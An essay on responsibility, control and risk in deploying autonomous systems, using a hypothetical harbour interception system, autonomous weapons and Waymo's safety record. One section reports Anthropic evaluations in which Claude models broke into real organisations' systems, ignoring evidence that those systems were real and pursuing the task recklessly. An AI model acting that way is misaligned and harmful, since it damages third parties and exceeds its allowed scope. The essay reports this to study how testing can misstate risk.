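Accepting responsibility in advance makes more difference to how many people are answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

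Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because a person either is answerable or is not. How much each person contributed may affect how strong their duty to explain is and whom the victims should approach first. Someone is not answerable for the crash if their faulty backup system would have caused it but never came into play. Even so, dozens of testers, designers, regulators and managers may have contributed something and had a duty to guard against crashes.

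On this view, there is too much responsibility. Nobody can question everyone who worked on a car, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener therefore gives acceptance a new role, in which a person who takes responsibility permits others to single them out. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, Kiener (2025) keeps both the power to take responsibility and the view that responsibility is abundant.

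Accepting responsibility in advance makes it fairer to question the volunteer, but it should not protect anyone else. If it did, a company could escape hard questions by finding a willing volunteer. When the harbour officer agrees to answer to the skipper, the skipper may still want an explanation from the manufacturer, and the officer has no right to waive the skipper's claim to one.

### Control over the risk

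The responsibility gap depends on the idea that deployers lack control over what an autonomous system does. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that deployers have enough control. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would make it occur, and it would not occur if she did not give that order. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, so a lucky hit does not count.

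By this test, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region does not control which target it bombs, because in slightly different circumstances it would have chosen another target or none. But she does control whether the region contains a weapon that may bomb something. Similarly, the harbour officer does not control whether the system stops this particular skipper, but he or she controls whether boats in the approaches face that risk.

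Himmelreich sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control the particular strike.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the particular strike.

Each claim has its critics, and Himmelreich abandons the third. He thinks the commander is responsible for taking the risk, and that people who hold her "responsible for the bombing" are right about how to treat her but imprecise about what she is responsible for. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. It would be absurd to excuse the killer because he did not control which one died.

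The killer meant to kill someone, so Himmelreich adds a more sympathetic case. A mountain rescue commander sends rangers to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. Everyone knows the rescue is dangerous, and the climber and one ranger are killed. People can fairly ask the commander to explain her decision, even if it was right. Whether she is also blameworthy depends on things like the evidence she had and the duties of her role.

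This control amounts to little more than being able to leave the system off, but it is enough for answerability. It also fits the charitable reading of the moral gambit as responsibility for deciding to run a risk. Himmelreich also thinks the deployer can foresee the danger, because anyone can work out that a weapon will sometimes misidentify its target. He leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk the commander took.

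Deployers can have more control than this if they set limits before launch. Wood (2026) argues that a person can control a weapon by setting the rules it follows, without approving each shot. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Other limits concern where and when the weapon operates, or what it must detect before it attacks. If an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields.

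Wood's test is whether the machine extends the user's will or takes over the user's judgment. A person who fixes the target, area and hours of an attack has made the important decisions before launch. But an analyst who approves whatever targets a computer recommends may have made none, even though they press the button every time. This is a useful warning against assuming that approving each action always gives a person control.

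At the harbour, the officer could confine the system to the main channel, turn it off when the fishing fleet is due, and require the radar and the heat camera to agree before it acts. A fast boat with no lights might still look like an attacker. But the officer would then have specific decisions to answer for, and could be asked why the system was on at that hour and who had checked when the fleet was due.

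Wood assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and he excludes machines that go on learning after launch. That excludes Matthias's lift controller, which learned while in use. Such a machine would still have some limits, since a lift cannot leave its shaft, but the rules it follows could change after someone had approved them.

Wood's argument also does not restore blame for careful deployers. He compares the user of an autonomous weapon to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier controls the grenade but not everything that follows, and might kill a civilian hiding inside. A deployer who chose sensible limits but was unlucky has a good answer for what happened and is not at fault.

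### What is left for acceptance to do

If Kiener, Himmelreich and Wood are right, the officer is answerable to the skipper with or without a signature. Accepting responsibility in advance can still be useful in several ways.

Accepting responsibility in advance can provide evidence of what an officer knew. An officer who signed a statement with the test results attached can hardly claim later that nobody mentioned small, dark boats. The statement can count against an officer who ignored a clear warning, and in favour of one who read everything and had good reasons to go ahead. But it proves very little if nobody read it before it was signed.

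When someone has accepted responsibility in advance, victims also know whom to ask first. Otherwise, the skipper might have to choose after the accident among the officer, the port authority, the manufacturer and a software contractor, each of whom could send him to one of the others.

Acceptance can also add duties or make existing ones more precise. A man who owes his friend a favour may already have a duty to help him move house, but if he promises to come at nine on Saturday with a van, the friend knows what to expect. Similarly, an officer could promise to visit the crew within a week, see the inquiry through, and keep the system off until the inquiry reports.

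There may also be harms for which nobody is answerable in Kiener's strict sense, because no one had a duty to guard against harms of that kind. A deployer could agree to answer for these as well. Blaming her for something so unexpected would be unfair, but asking her to explain what she knows about it does not seem unfair.

People can also bind themselves to pay for harm that was not their fault. Guarantors do this when they agree to cover someone else's loan, and a deployer can do the same. Champagne and Tonkens consider a system that compensates anyone harmed by a robot and punishes nobody, but they think it would leave out justice. They may be right, but a skipper with a disabled boat needs the money whether or not anyone deserves blame.

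| What might follow from a harm | Can acceptance in advance create it? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | No | Fault, such as taking an unjustified risk or ignoring a warning |
| Punishment | Not as something deserved; a law could attach a penalty to signing | Fault for serious crimes, and a law that makes the act an offence |
| Answerability | Yes, for people involved with the system, though many of them may be answerable already | On Kiener's later view, causing a harm that one had a duty to guard against |
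| A duty to compensate | Yes, by a promise or contract to pay | Otherwise, the law on fault and strict liability |

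## Estimating harms and benefits before deployment

If the system disables a fishing boat, the officer's fault will depend largely on whether the risk was worth taking, which the officer has to judge beforehand. The officer needs a rough idea of what the system could do wrong, how often and how badly, and of what would happen if it stayed off, as well as how good the evidence for each estimate is. An officer who signs without this information has little idea what risk they are accepting.

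### Known odds, uncertain odds and surprises

Some failures have known odds. If the manufacturer has sold ten thousand identical battery packs and forty failed in their first year, the officer can expect about one pack in 250 to fail. Nobody can tell which packs will fail, but the officer can keep spares. Economists often reserve the word "risk" for cases like this.

The odds of a wrong stop, in which the system disables a harmless boat, are uncertain. The testers know it can happen, but the true rate might be one in 500 encounters or one in 50,000. They should therefore give a range, and the officer should ask how they arrived at it.

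There are also outcomes that no one has thought of. After a month, local teenagers might discover that a dark dinghy at full throttle sets the system off, and start triggering it for fun. If someone had raised this at the planning meeting, it would have become an ordinary uncertainty, with a rough estimate and perhaps a countermeasure. This is a good reason to ask more people, including the fishing crews, what could go wrong. Some surprises will remain, and the officer can prepare for them only with general precautions, such as keeping a rescue boat crewed whenever the system is on, since it can help anyone adrift, whatever the cause.

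### Why a reliable machine can still be unpredictable

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) imagines an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if its makers have found it exceptionally reliable, the people who launch it can't know in advance exactly what it will do, because they don't know what is in the tunnels.

The drone is technically predictable if it behaves consistently and handles data unlike its training data. It is operationally unpredictable because its actions depend on surroundings its users have not seen.

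Technical predictability varies with a system's design. Engineers can follow how a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, will treat a given input, but this is much harder with a neural network. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it with high confidence, and testers can't try every such change.

More testing or a simpler model can make a machine technically more predictable, but neither helps much with a tunnel that nobody has surveyed. Users have to learn about the tunnel or send the drone only into places they know. The harbour officer could learn a lot from a month of radar logs and a talk with the fishing crews. Attackers are harder to study because they may change their behaviour once they learn how the system picks its targets, for example by approaching slowly with their lights on.

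Unpredictable actions are often harmless. If a small drone in an empty mine turns left where its users expected it to turn right, nobody is worse off. An unexpected action does cause harm, however, if it leaves people adrift at night. A deployer mainly needs to know what the machine can do and how much harm each action could cause, which is easier than predicting its route.

### Foreseeing a type of harm

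In *Known Unknowns* (2021), a later report on data problems in military systems, Holland Michel warns that autonomous systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This is true of particular failures, but people can often anticipate the type of failure, as the officer can with dark, fast fishing boats.

A description of a type of harm is probably specific enough if it could change what the officer does. "Something may go wrong" is too vague to help, and nobody can predict the exact boat and hour. "The system may disable small boats running without lights" is specific enough, because the officer can ask for trials with such boats and urge the fishing crews to carry a spare lamp.

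An officer who has read that small, unlit boats confuse the system can foresee much more than one who knows only that machines sometimes fail. But knowing the type of harm is not enough to estimate how often it will occur.

### A thousand trials without a mistake

The harbour figures that follow are hypothetical. Suppose the manufacturer has run 1,000 trials in which a harmless boat approached the harbour, and the system never disabled one. This result doesn't prove that the system will never disable a harmless boat.

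Surgeons face the same temptation when they have performed a new operation many times without a disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for such cases. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. For the harbour system, that limit is about 3 wrong stops per 1,000 uses, where a use is one encounter with a harmless boat.

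The rule estimates how high the true rate could be before a clean record became surprising. If the chance of a wrong stop is p in each trial, the chance of 1,000 trials without one is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. In general, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The rule uses 3 because e^(−3) is about 0.05.

Suppose the system will meet 500 harmless boats over a season. At a rate of 3 per 1,000, the officer should expect 500 × 0.003 = 1.5 wrong stops. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997^500, or about 78%. So even a system with a perfect score in testing could be more likely than not to make a wrong stop during the season.

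The true rate may be much lower than this pessimistic bound. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance of any wrong stop during the season is only about 5%. An officer who treated every possible rate as equally likely before learning of the trials would then put the chance at about one in three. That starting point is crude, and someone who knew how similar systems had performed could choose a better one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, discuss how to use such prior information when no event has occurred.

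The bound is still the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to accept responsibility. An officer who signs believing that a wrong stop is very unlikely has misunderstood the evidence, even if none occurs that season.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

Most wrong stops will hurt nobody. Suppose one in ten causes a serious injury, perhaps because the boat drifts onto rocks. The bound is then 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 serious injuries a season, or about one every seven seasons.

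Suppose also that, without the system, attacks cause an average of 2 serious injuries a season. That average could come from a one-in-ten chance each season of an attack that injures twenty people. The central estimate is that the system would prevent 1 of these 2 injuries, but it might prevent as few as 0.1 or as many as 1.5.

| Serious injuries prevented per season | Net benefit with no wrong stops | Net benefit at the bound of 0.15 injuries caused |
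|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (low estimate) | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| 1 (central estimate) | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 (high estimate) | 1.5 | 1.35 |

On the central estimate, the system prevents far more injuries than it causes. Wrong stops would have to be almost seven times as frequent as the bound allows for it to cause as many injuries as it prevents. At the low end, the result could be anything from 0.1 fewer injuries to 0.05 more, so the officer can't tell whether the system does more good than harm.

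More trials would help a little. If the low estimate is right, the system breaks even at 2 wrong stops per 1,000 uses, and 1,500 trials without a wrong stop would lower the upper bound to that rate. After 3,000 such trials, the bound on the harm would fall to 0.05 injuries, and the benefit would exceed it even at the low estimate.

But most of the uncertainty is about the benefit, which depends on how likely an attack is and how well the attackers disguise their boats. The police may know little about either, and trials with harmless boats do not reduce this uncertainty. The manufacturer can use these trials to count wrong stops, so a careful deployer may end up with a precise figure for the harm but little more than a guess for the benefit.

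The officer should make the same calculation for the alternatives. A version that waits for a person to approve each interception might prevent fewer injuries from attacks but cause far fewer wrong stops. Totals also leave out who gets hurt, which matters because the fishing crews never agreed to the risk.

### When the trials differ from use

Winkler and colleagues state the 3/n rule for independent trials. If the testers sent the same ten boats down the same channel a hundred times each in calm weather, their 1,000 results are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent trials.

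The mix of boats matters too. Suppose that only 40 of the 1,000 trials used small, dark, fast boats, and that the system never mistakes any other kind for an attacker. The bound for dark boats is 3/40, or 7.5%. If 20 of the season's 500 boats are dark, this allows 1.5 wrong stops, the same as before, because dark boats are as common in the season as they were in the trials.

If 100 of the 500 boats are dark, perhaps because nights are longer in winter, the clean record is consistent with up to 7.5 wrong stops and 0.75 serious injuries. That would cancel most of the benefit in the central estimate, even though the test results are the same. If the testers never tested the system on a dark boat, the clean record puts no limit on how often it will stop one.

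A software update causes a similar problem, because trials of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The officer may not hear about an update that the manufacturer considers routine.

### Waymo's streets and freeways

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because they have travelled much further than any harbour system is likely to. They may also be a fair guide to AI in weapons, which Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, expects to have similar reliability problems, including latent faults and poor handling of uncertainty.

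By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the rate was 95% lower. These figures include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million earlier miles, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where the robotaxis had a higher rate.

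This is far better evidence than a thousand clean trials, but Waymo acknowledges its limits. The human benchmark covers surface streets but not freeways, where the company had driven few miles. Waymo also had too few miles to assess deaths separately. The improvement also varied by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 48%.

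Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. By May 2026, its cars had been in 13 incidents involving closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Roads & Bridges reported in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company paused its freeway service, recalled nearly 4,000 cars and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

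On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

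The ban does not undermine Waymo's record on city streets. The 82% figure provided very good evidence about those streets but hardly any about freeway construction zones.

In July, unlike when the freeway service began, Waymo knew that its cars sometimes failed to recognise closures, though it couldn't have known that three of them would enter a particular closure on 5 November. Before resuming, it needed good evidence that the fix worked, and the miles its cars had driven before the fix could not provide that.

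Minimum test distances can also give false reassurance. California now requires 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. If a car covers that distance without an injury crash, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of 60 per million miles on its injury-crash rate, about sixteen times Waymo's human benchmark. An average human driver would have about an 83% chance of driving the same distance without an injury crash. Testers would need about 800,000 miles without one to bring the bound down to the human rate. The state also sets other safety criteria.

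### When testers are wrong about the test

Before the AI company Anthropic releases a new Claude model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a misconfiguration connected models to the internet, although testers had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the exercises knew about the connection.

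Anthropic found the three incidents in six test runs out of the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, in runs its first search had missed.

The low overall rate is a poor guide to how the models behave in the conditions that led to the incidents. Anthropic later built simulations resembling the most serious incident. The model involved in it took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These percentages are probably too high because the auditing software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in practice. Still, the gap between these percentages and one run in 23,500 is a strong reason to ask which conditions an overall rate includes. The harbour's dark boats raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

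Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour, but in September it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It had seen milder forms of this behaviour before, but its pre-release tests had not shown that anything so severe was possible. The correction matters to deployers because disconnecting a test from the internet doesn't change how a model treats evidence elsewhere.

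Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack and additional safeguards are running. That is plausible, but the tests did not reproduce those conditions. The company also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build tests that reliably represent real use.

Similarly, a manufacturer at the harbour might report 1,000 trials with live cameras when the cameras were, by mistake, replaying old recordings. No statistical rule would catch this, so someone needs to visit the test site and check.

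### Signs of an uninformed acceptance

A few questions will often reveal whether an officer understood what they were accepting. Admitting ignorance is not a bad sign. An officer who says, "Nobody has tried it in fog, so I turn it off in fog," is better informed than one who has no doubts. The following are more worrying:

- The officer knows that the system made no wrong stops in testing, but not how many trials there were or how many used small, unlit boats.
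- The officer is surprised to hear that a wrong stop during the season could be more likely than not.
- Nobody has estimated how many injuries the system would prevent, or the only estimate came from the company selling it.
- The manufacturer has updated the software since the trials, or the harbour has extended the area the system covers, and the officer signed on the strength of the old results.
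- The manufacturer's list of known weaknesses is blank. Almost every complex system has some, so either nobody looked or somebody left them out.
- The officer can't think of any test result that would have made them leave the system off.

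## Whether the risk may be imposed on other people

An officer who makes a moral gambit agrees to bear its consequences, but the fishing crews have not agreed to the risk. Deciding who will answer for a harm does not settle whether anyone may risk causing it. Suppose a man wants to race his car through a village at night, and promises to face the family of anyone he hits, pay them everything he owns and go to prison. The villagers could believe him and still refuse to let him drive.

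An ambulance driver may speed to hospital with a dying patient even if nobody has agreed to take the blame for an accident. If she knocks down a cyclist, she still owes him an explanation, and someone may owe him money. McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* starts from the similar observations that people may impose some risks on others only with their consent and other risks without it, and that at least sometimes they must compensate anyone who is hurt.

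Getting everyone's consent is rarely possible, though it would be the simplest solution. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that if everyone's consent were required, any resident of a town could stop everyone else from driving, and they could stop her from heating her house with coal. A harbour with thousands of users would have the same problem. The officer therefore needs a way to tell which risks are acceptable without consent.

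### Gambling with other people's lives

Taddeo and Blanchard forbid moral gambits with lethal autonomous weapons, however willing the deployer is to accept responsibility. They call a weapon lethal if its users intend to kill or permanently injure people with it.

They base their argument about civilians on the principle of distinction, which gives civilians immunity from attack in war. They argue that using a weapon does not respect that immunity if nobody can predict whom it will pick out and attack.

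Soldiers are a harder case, because many philosophers think soldiers give up the right not to be killed when they fight. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that soldiers give it up only on certain terms, including that attacks must be militarily necessary. A country fighting for its survival might be able to justify almost any weapon, but such emergencies are rare. Taddeo and Blanchard also worry that the speed of autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for calling their use necessary.

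Another condition comes from the moral equality of combatants, the idea that soldiers on both sides fight under the same rules. Soldiers can expect their enemies not to kill wantonly or carelessly. In Taddeo and Blanchard's view, a soldier who dies because a weapon did something unintended has died because of a gamble someone else took.

The argument is stronger for civilians than for soldiers. If a weapon attacks an enemy tank as planned, the crew die because someone decided to destroy tanks there, and no gambit has been lost. The complaint about a lost gambit applies only to mistakes, which also happen with ordinary weapons.

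### Whether the line is in the right place

Artillery is a useful comparison, because shells also kill people nobody meant to hit. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter and can aim well away from a village, whereas a weapon that finds its own targets may fail in ways nobody has measured.

This difference is real, but it concerns how well people understand the risk. An autonomous weapon that hunts submarines in the deep ocean may be easier to predict than a howitzer firing near a town. Taddeo and Blanchard's conclusion applies to lethal weapons only to the extent that their choice of human targets is unpredictable. In his later paper *Robots and respect*, Sparrow grants that the usual criticisms do not rule out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles against particular kinds of targets. He thinks using them against infantry in cities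 is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, and he looks for a deeper objection in the foundations of just war theory.

Non-lethal weapons can also kill. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this, and allow gambits with them only if there is strong assurance that the risk of accidental death is as low as possible. A weapon's purpose makes some difference to this risk. When a lethal weapon attacks the wrong person, the victim will often die. At the harbour, stopping a boat by mistake injures someone only if something else also goes wrong, such as the boat drifting onto rocks.

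But a weapon's purpose doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Suppose the harbour buys a missile that sinks unmanned boats. It counts as non-lethal because its purpose is to destroy equipment. If it mistakes the skipper's boat for an unmanned one, he and his deckhand will probably die. Making the risk as low as possible does not solve this, because the lowest achievable risk may still be high. Taddeo and Blanchard leave the acceptable level of risk to later work, but that level matters more than whether the weapon is called lethal.

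The remaining objection is that a lethal autonomous weapon might kill fewer people than soldiers would. Erich Riesen makes this case in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian who keeps a gun for protection. A machine can hold its fire until the target is more certain, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. Riesen also mentions a proposed machine that would target people's weapons instead of the people holding them. He argues only that armies should continue developing such systems, and he assumes that the systems will eventually follow the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled weapons do.

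Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that a lower death toll does not entitle anyone to gamble with a particular person's life. This is a good answer to someone who cares only about totals, but it is less convincing to a civilian who would be more likely to die if soldiers attacked instead.

### A tolerance level for failures

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend some lethal autonomous weapons from that civilian's point of view. They agree with Sparrow that saving more lives overall does not automatically justify killing someone, but they reject his comparison with child soldiers. They argue that adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow, and that the same would be true of those who deploy nearly autonomous weapons.

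Their proposal borrows from engineering the idea of a tolerance level, which is the reliability a system must achieve given its cost, its value and who suffers when it fails. Suppose engineers build a bridge to the right standard, and it collapses and kills people after rain so heavy that it occurs only once in 300 years. The deaths are nobody's fault, because the money needed for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. If the builder had put too much sand in the concrete, the builder would be to blame.

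For some products, a single failure shows very little about whether the product is safe enough. If a standard allows a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in up to 1 patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets it. The company may still owe that patient compensation, even if selling the drug was justified.

With autonomous weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only in suitable conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths, but some civilians might die even if everyone did their part, and then no one would be to blame. Simpson and Müller think this could be acceptable if the weapons expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

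The example used to explain why this is fair involves 20 million people, each with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. Policies E and F in the table come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
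| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it multiplies a million people's risk by five. Policy G is unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could be like G. The soldiers they replace would face no risk, and enemy civilians would face less than they do now. Simpson and Müller compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers gain if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

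The critics' best reply is that this comparison assumes the war would happen anyway. If a government attacks only because it can send machines instead of its own soldiers, the weapons have made the civilians less safe, because they would otherwise have had peace. Simpson and Müller take this worry seriously and present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

Critics also say that being hunted by a machine is disrespectful in a way that an attack by soldiers is not. Simpson and Müller expect the sense of disrespect to fade as robots become common, as it did with artillery. This reply is less persuasive than their argument about risk, because people can get used to being treated with disrespect.

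Simpson and Müller sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", and their best argument against a ban is that it could also have victims. If a weapon would halve the number of civilians killed in a war that will happen anyway, someone should be able to tell civilians there why they must face the greater danger. This argument requires good evidence that the weapon is safer. Simpson and Müller leave open whether autonomous weapons are likely to meet this condition, though they expect that some will, for example those used underwater or against armoured vehicles.

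### Paying for risk and sharing its benefits

The comparison with soldiers does not cover every case. Some fishing crews may be in no danger from an attack on the harbour, so they would be safest with the system off. Philosophers have proposed more general tests for whether such people may be put at risk.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks how small a chance of harm can be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. He finds no principled cut-off for theories on which stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. He considers three ways to treat a risky act:

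- Forbid it, even if it turns out to hurt nobody.
- Allow it if those who are hurt receive compensation.
- Allow it if everyone who faces the risk receives compensation.

Compensating only the injured is simpler, but it leaves fear uncompensated. Nozick imagines a person who hears that a man slipped, broke his arm and won $2,000 in compensation, and who thinks the man was lucky. If a stranger then said, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000," the same person would spend the month jumping at noises. Fishing crews might similarly fear a machine that could stop them in the dark, though a small enough risk may cause no fear.

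Nozick thinks paying everyone at risk seems fairer than compensating only the injured, but he expects it to be extremely cumbersome. Suppose the harbour has 10,000 users and an expected 0.15 serious injuries a season, with each injury valued at $1 million. Compensating the injured would cost an average of $150,000 a season. Paying each user $15 would cost the same but require 10,000 payments. The users could then pool their money to compensate anyone who was hurt.

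Nozick's "Principle of Compensation" applies to people who are forbidden to do something because it might harm others. If a ban on driving seriously disadvantages a person with epilepsy, those who are safer as a result should compensate them, perhaps by paying for taxis. If the harbour banned boats without lights or radio beacons because they might be attackers, some crews could not afford the equipment and would lose their living. Under the principle, the harbour should help them buy it.

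In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) calls Nozick's principles on risk and compensation highly dubious. Warren quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that if people could use force against merely risky activities, there would be virtually no limit to its use. The harbour system uses force in this way when it stops a boat that looks dangerous. Its managers should at least decide beforehand, and publish, what makes a boat dangerous enough to stop.

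Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others and asks when something can override it. If a greater total benefit were enough, a factory could endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. If each risk had to benefit the person who faced it, nobody could drive past a stranger's house. People might accept each other's driving because they all drive, but that does not justify the risk to someone who lives near a factory and never uses its products. But she may still benefit from other products whose factories endanger someone else.

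Hansson therefore considers the whole system of risks and benefits. His final rule is that the system must benefit each person who faces its risks and give her a fair share of the gains. He requires a fair share because a system could leave everyone slightly better off and still give labourers all the dangerous work and other people nearly all the gains.

Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal, and it leaves a lot of room for excuses. A port authority could tell the fishing crews that they benefit from trade in some general way. Its argument would be more convincing if it could point to something the crews receive, such as cheaper moorings or a rescue boat they would not otherwise have.

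### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, but they disagree about when to assess people's complaints. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends assessing them ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On this view, a person with a 15 in a million chance of a broken back has only a weak complaint, even if she is later the one hurt.

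In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The second vaccine may be the better choice for every child, so ex ante contractualism allows it.

The ex post objection is that about 1,000 children will then die. Each loses far more than a child with a paralysed leg would have lost. Critics think this loss should count in full even though nobody yet knows who will suffer it.

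The disagreement would matter at the harbour if the system's only benefit were convenience. Suppose that each season it saved each user several hours of waiting but exposed them to a 15 in a million risk of serious injury. Most users might accept that. But if a hundred similar harbours used such a system, about fifteen people would be seriously injured every season, and each of them would have a much stronger complaint than someone who had to wait. Taken strictly, though, the ex post view would also rule out parcel deliveries, because sooner or later a van will kill someone. The two views are closer when the system's purpose is to prevent attacks, because people could be seriously injured whether or not it is used.

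Another problem with ex ante contractualism is that people's prospects depend on what the decision-maker knows. An officer could make everyone's risk look equal by never asking who sails at night. Estimates of risk should therefore use whatever the officer could reasonably find out.

### The risk to 10,000 harbour users

Suppose 10,000 people use the harbour each season and share the risk of wrong stops equally. At the pessimistic bound from the manufacturer's trials, wrong stops cause an expected 0.15 serious injuries, a risk of 15 in a million for each user. Without the system, attacks would cause two injuries a season, or 200 in a million for each user if they threaten the same people. Preventing one of those injuries lowers each user's risk by 100 in a million, so the total risk with the system, including wrong stops, is 115 in a million.

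If attacks threaten only the crews of large ships, the system still prevents one injury, but it raises the risk to the 10,000 other users from zero to 15 in a million.

| Test | The same people are protected | Only ships' crews are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits against total risks | Permits | Permits |
| Simpson and Müller's conditions, applied to the harbour | Permits, if the risk is as low as the technology allows | Forbids, because the other users are less safe |
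| Nozick's options | Could permit, with compensation for the injured | Does not settle it, but there is a stronger case for paying everyone at risk |
| Hansson's fair system | Permits, if the benefits are fairly shared | Forbids, unless the other users benefit fairly in some other way |
| Ex ante contractualism | Permits | Probably permits, if the ships' crews are few |

If there are 1,000 crew members, preventing one injury lowers each one's risk by 1,000 in a million. They would have a much stronger complaint about leaving the system off than the other users would have about a 15 in a million risk. A contractualist could say that harming people is worse than failing to protect them, but harm would have to count almost seventy times as much for the other users' complaint to be stronger.

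Hansson's test seems better here because the harbour can afford to meet it. If $15 a person, or a rescue boat that the shipping companies pay for, would give the other users a fair share of the benefit, there is little excuse for asking them to bear the risk for nothing.

The system can also be unfair while making the average user safer. Suppose attacks threaten all 10,000 users equally, but the system only makes mistakes about small boats at night, which carry 500 of the users. For each of those 500 people, the system lowers the risk from attacks by 100 in a million but adds a risk of 300 in a million from wrong stops, so they are less safe with it on. The harbour could give them lamps and radio beacons, but they would be safer with the system on only if this cut its mistakes by more than two thirds.

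At the low estimate of 0.1 injuries prevented a season, the system could increase the overall risk even to the users it is meant to protect, reducing their risk by 10 in a million while adding 15 in a million.

### When nobody knows the odds

If the testers never tried small, dark boats, the officer cannot tell the people on them that their risk is 15 in a million. Hansson describes someone who checks a revolver and concludes that it is empty. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, because he was sure enough for ordinary purposes but not sure enough to risk his life. Fishing crews can likewise reasonably worry that the harbour's experts have made a mistake.

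Simpson and Müller's conditions and Hansson's rule both require that the people at risk will be better off, and the officer cannot show this without reliable odds. Without those odds, there are also no agreed prospects to compare under ex ante contractualism, and nobody can work out a fair payment for everyone at risk. The harbour can still promise to compensate anyone who is injured, because it can assess an injury after it happens, but it needs enough money or insurance to cover the injuries in a bad season.

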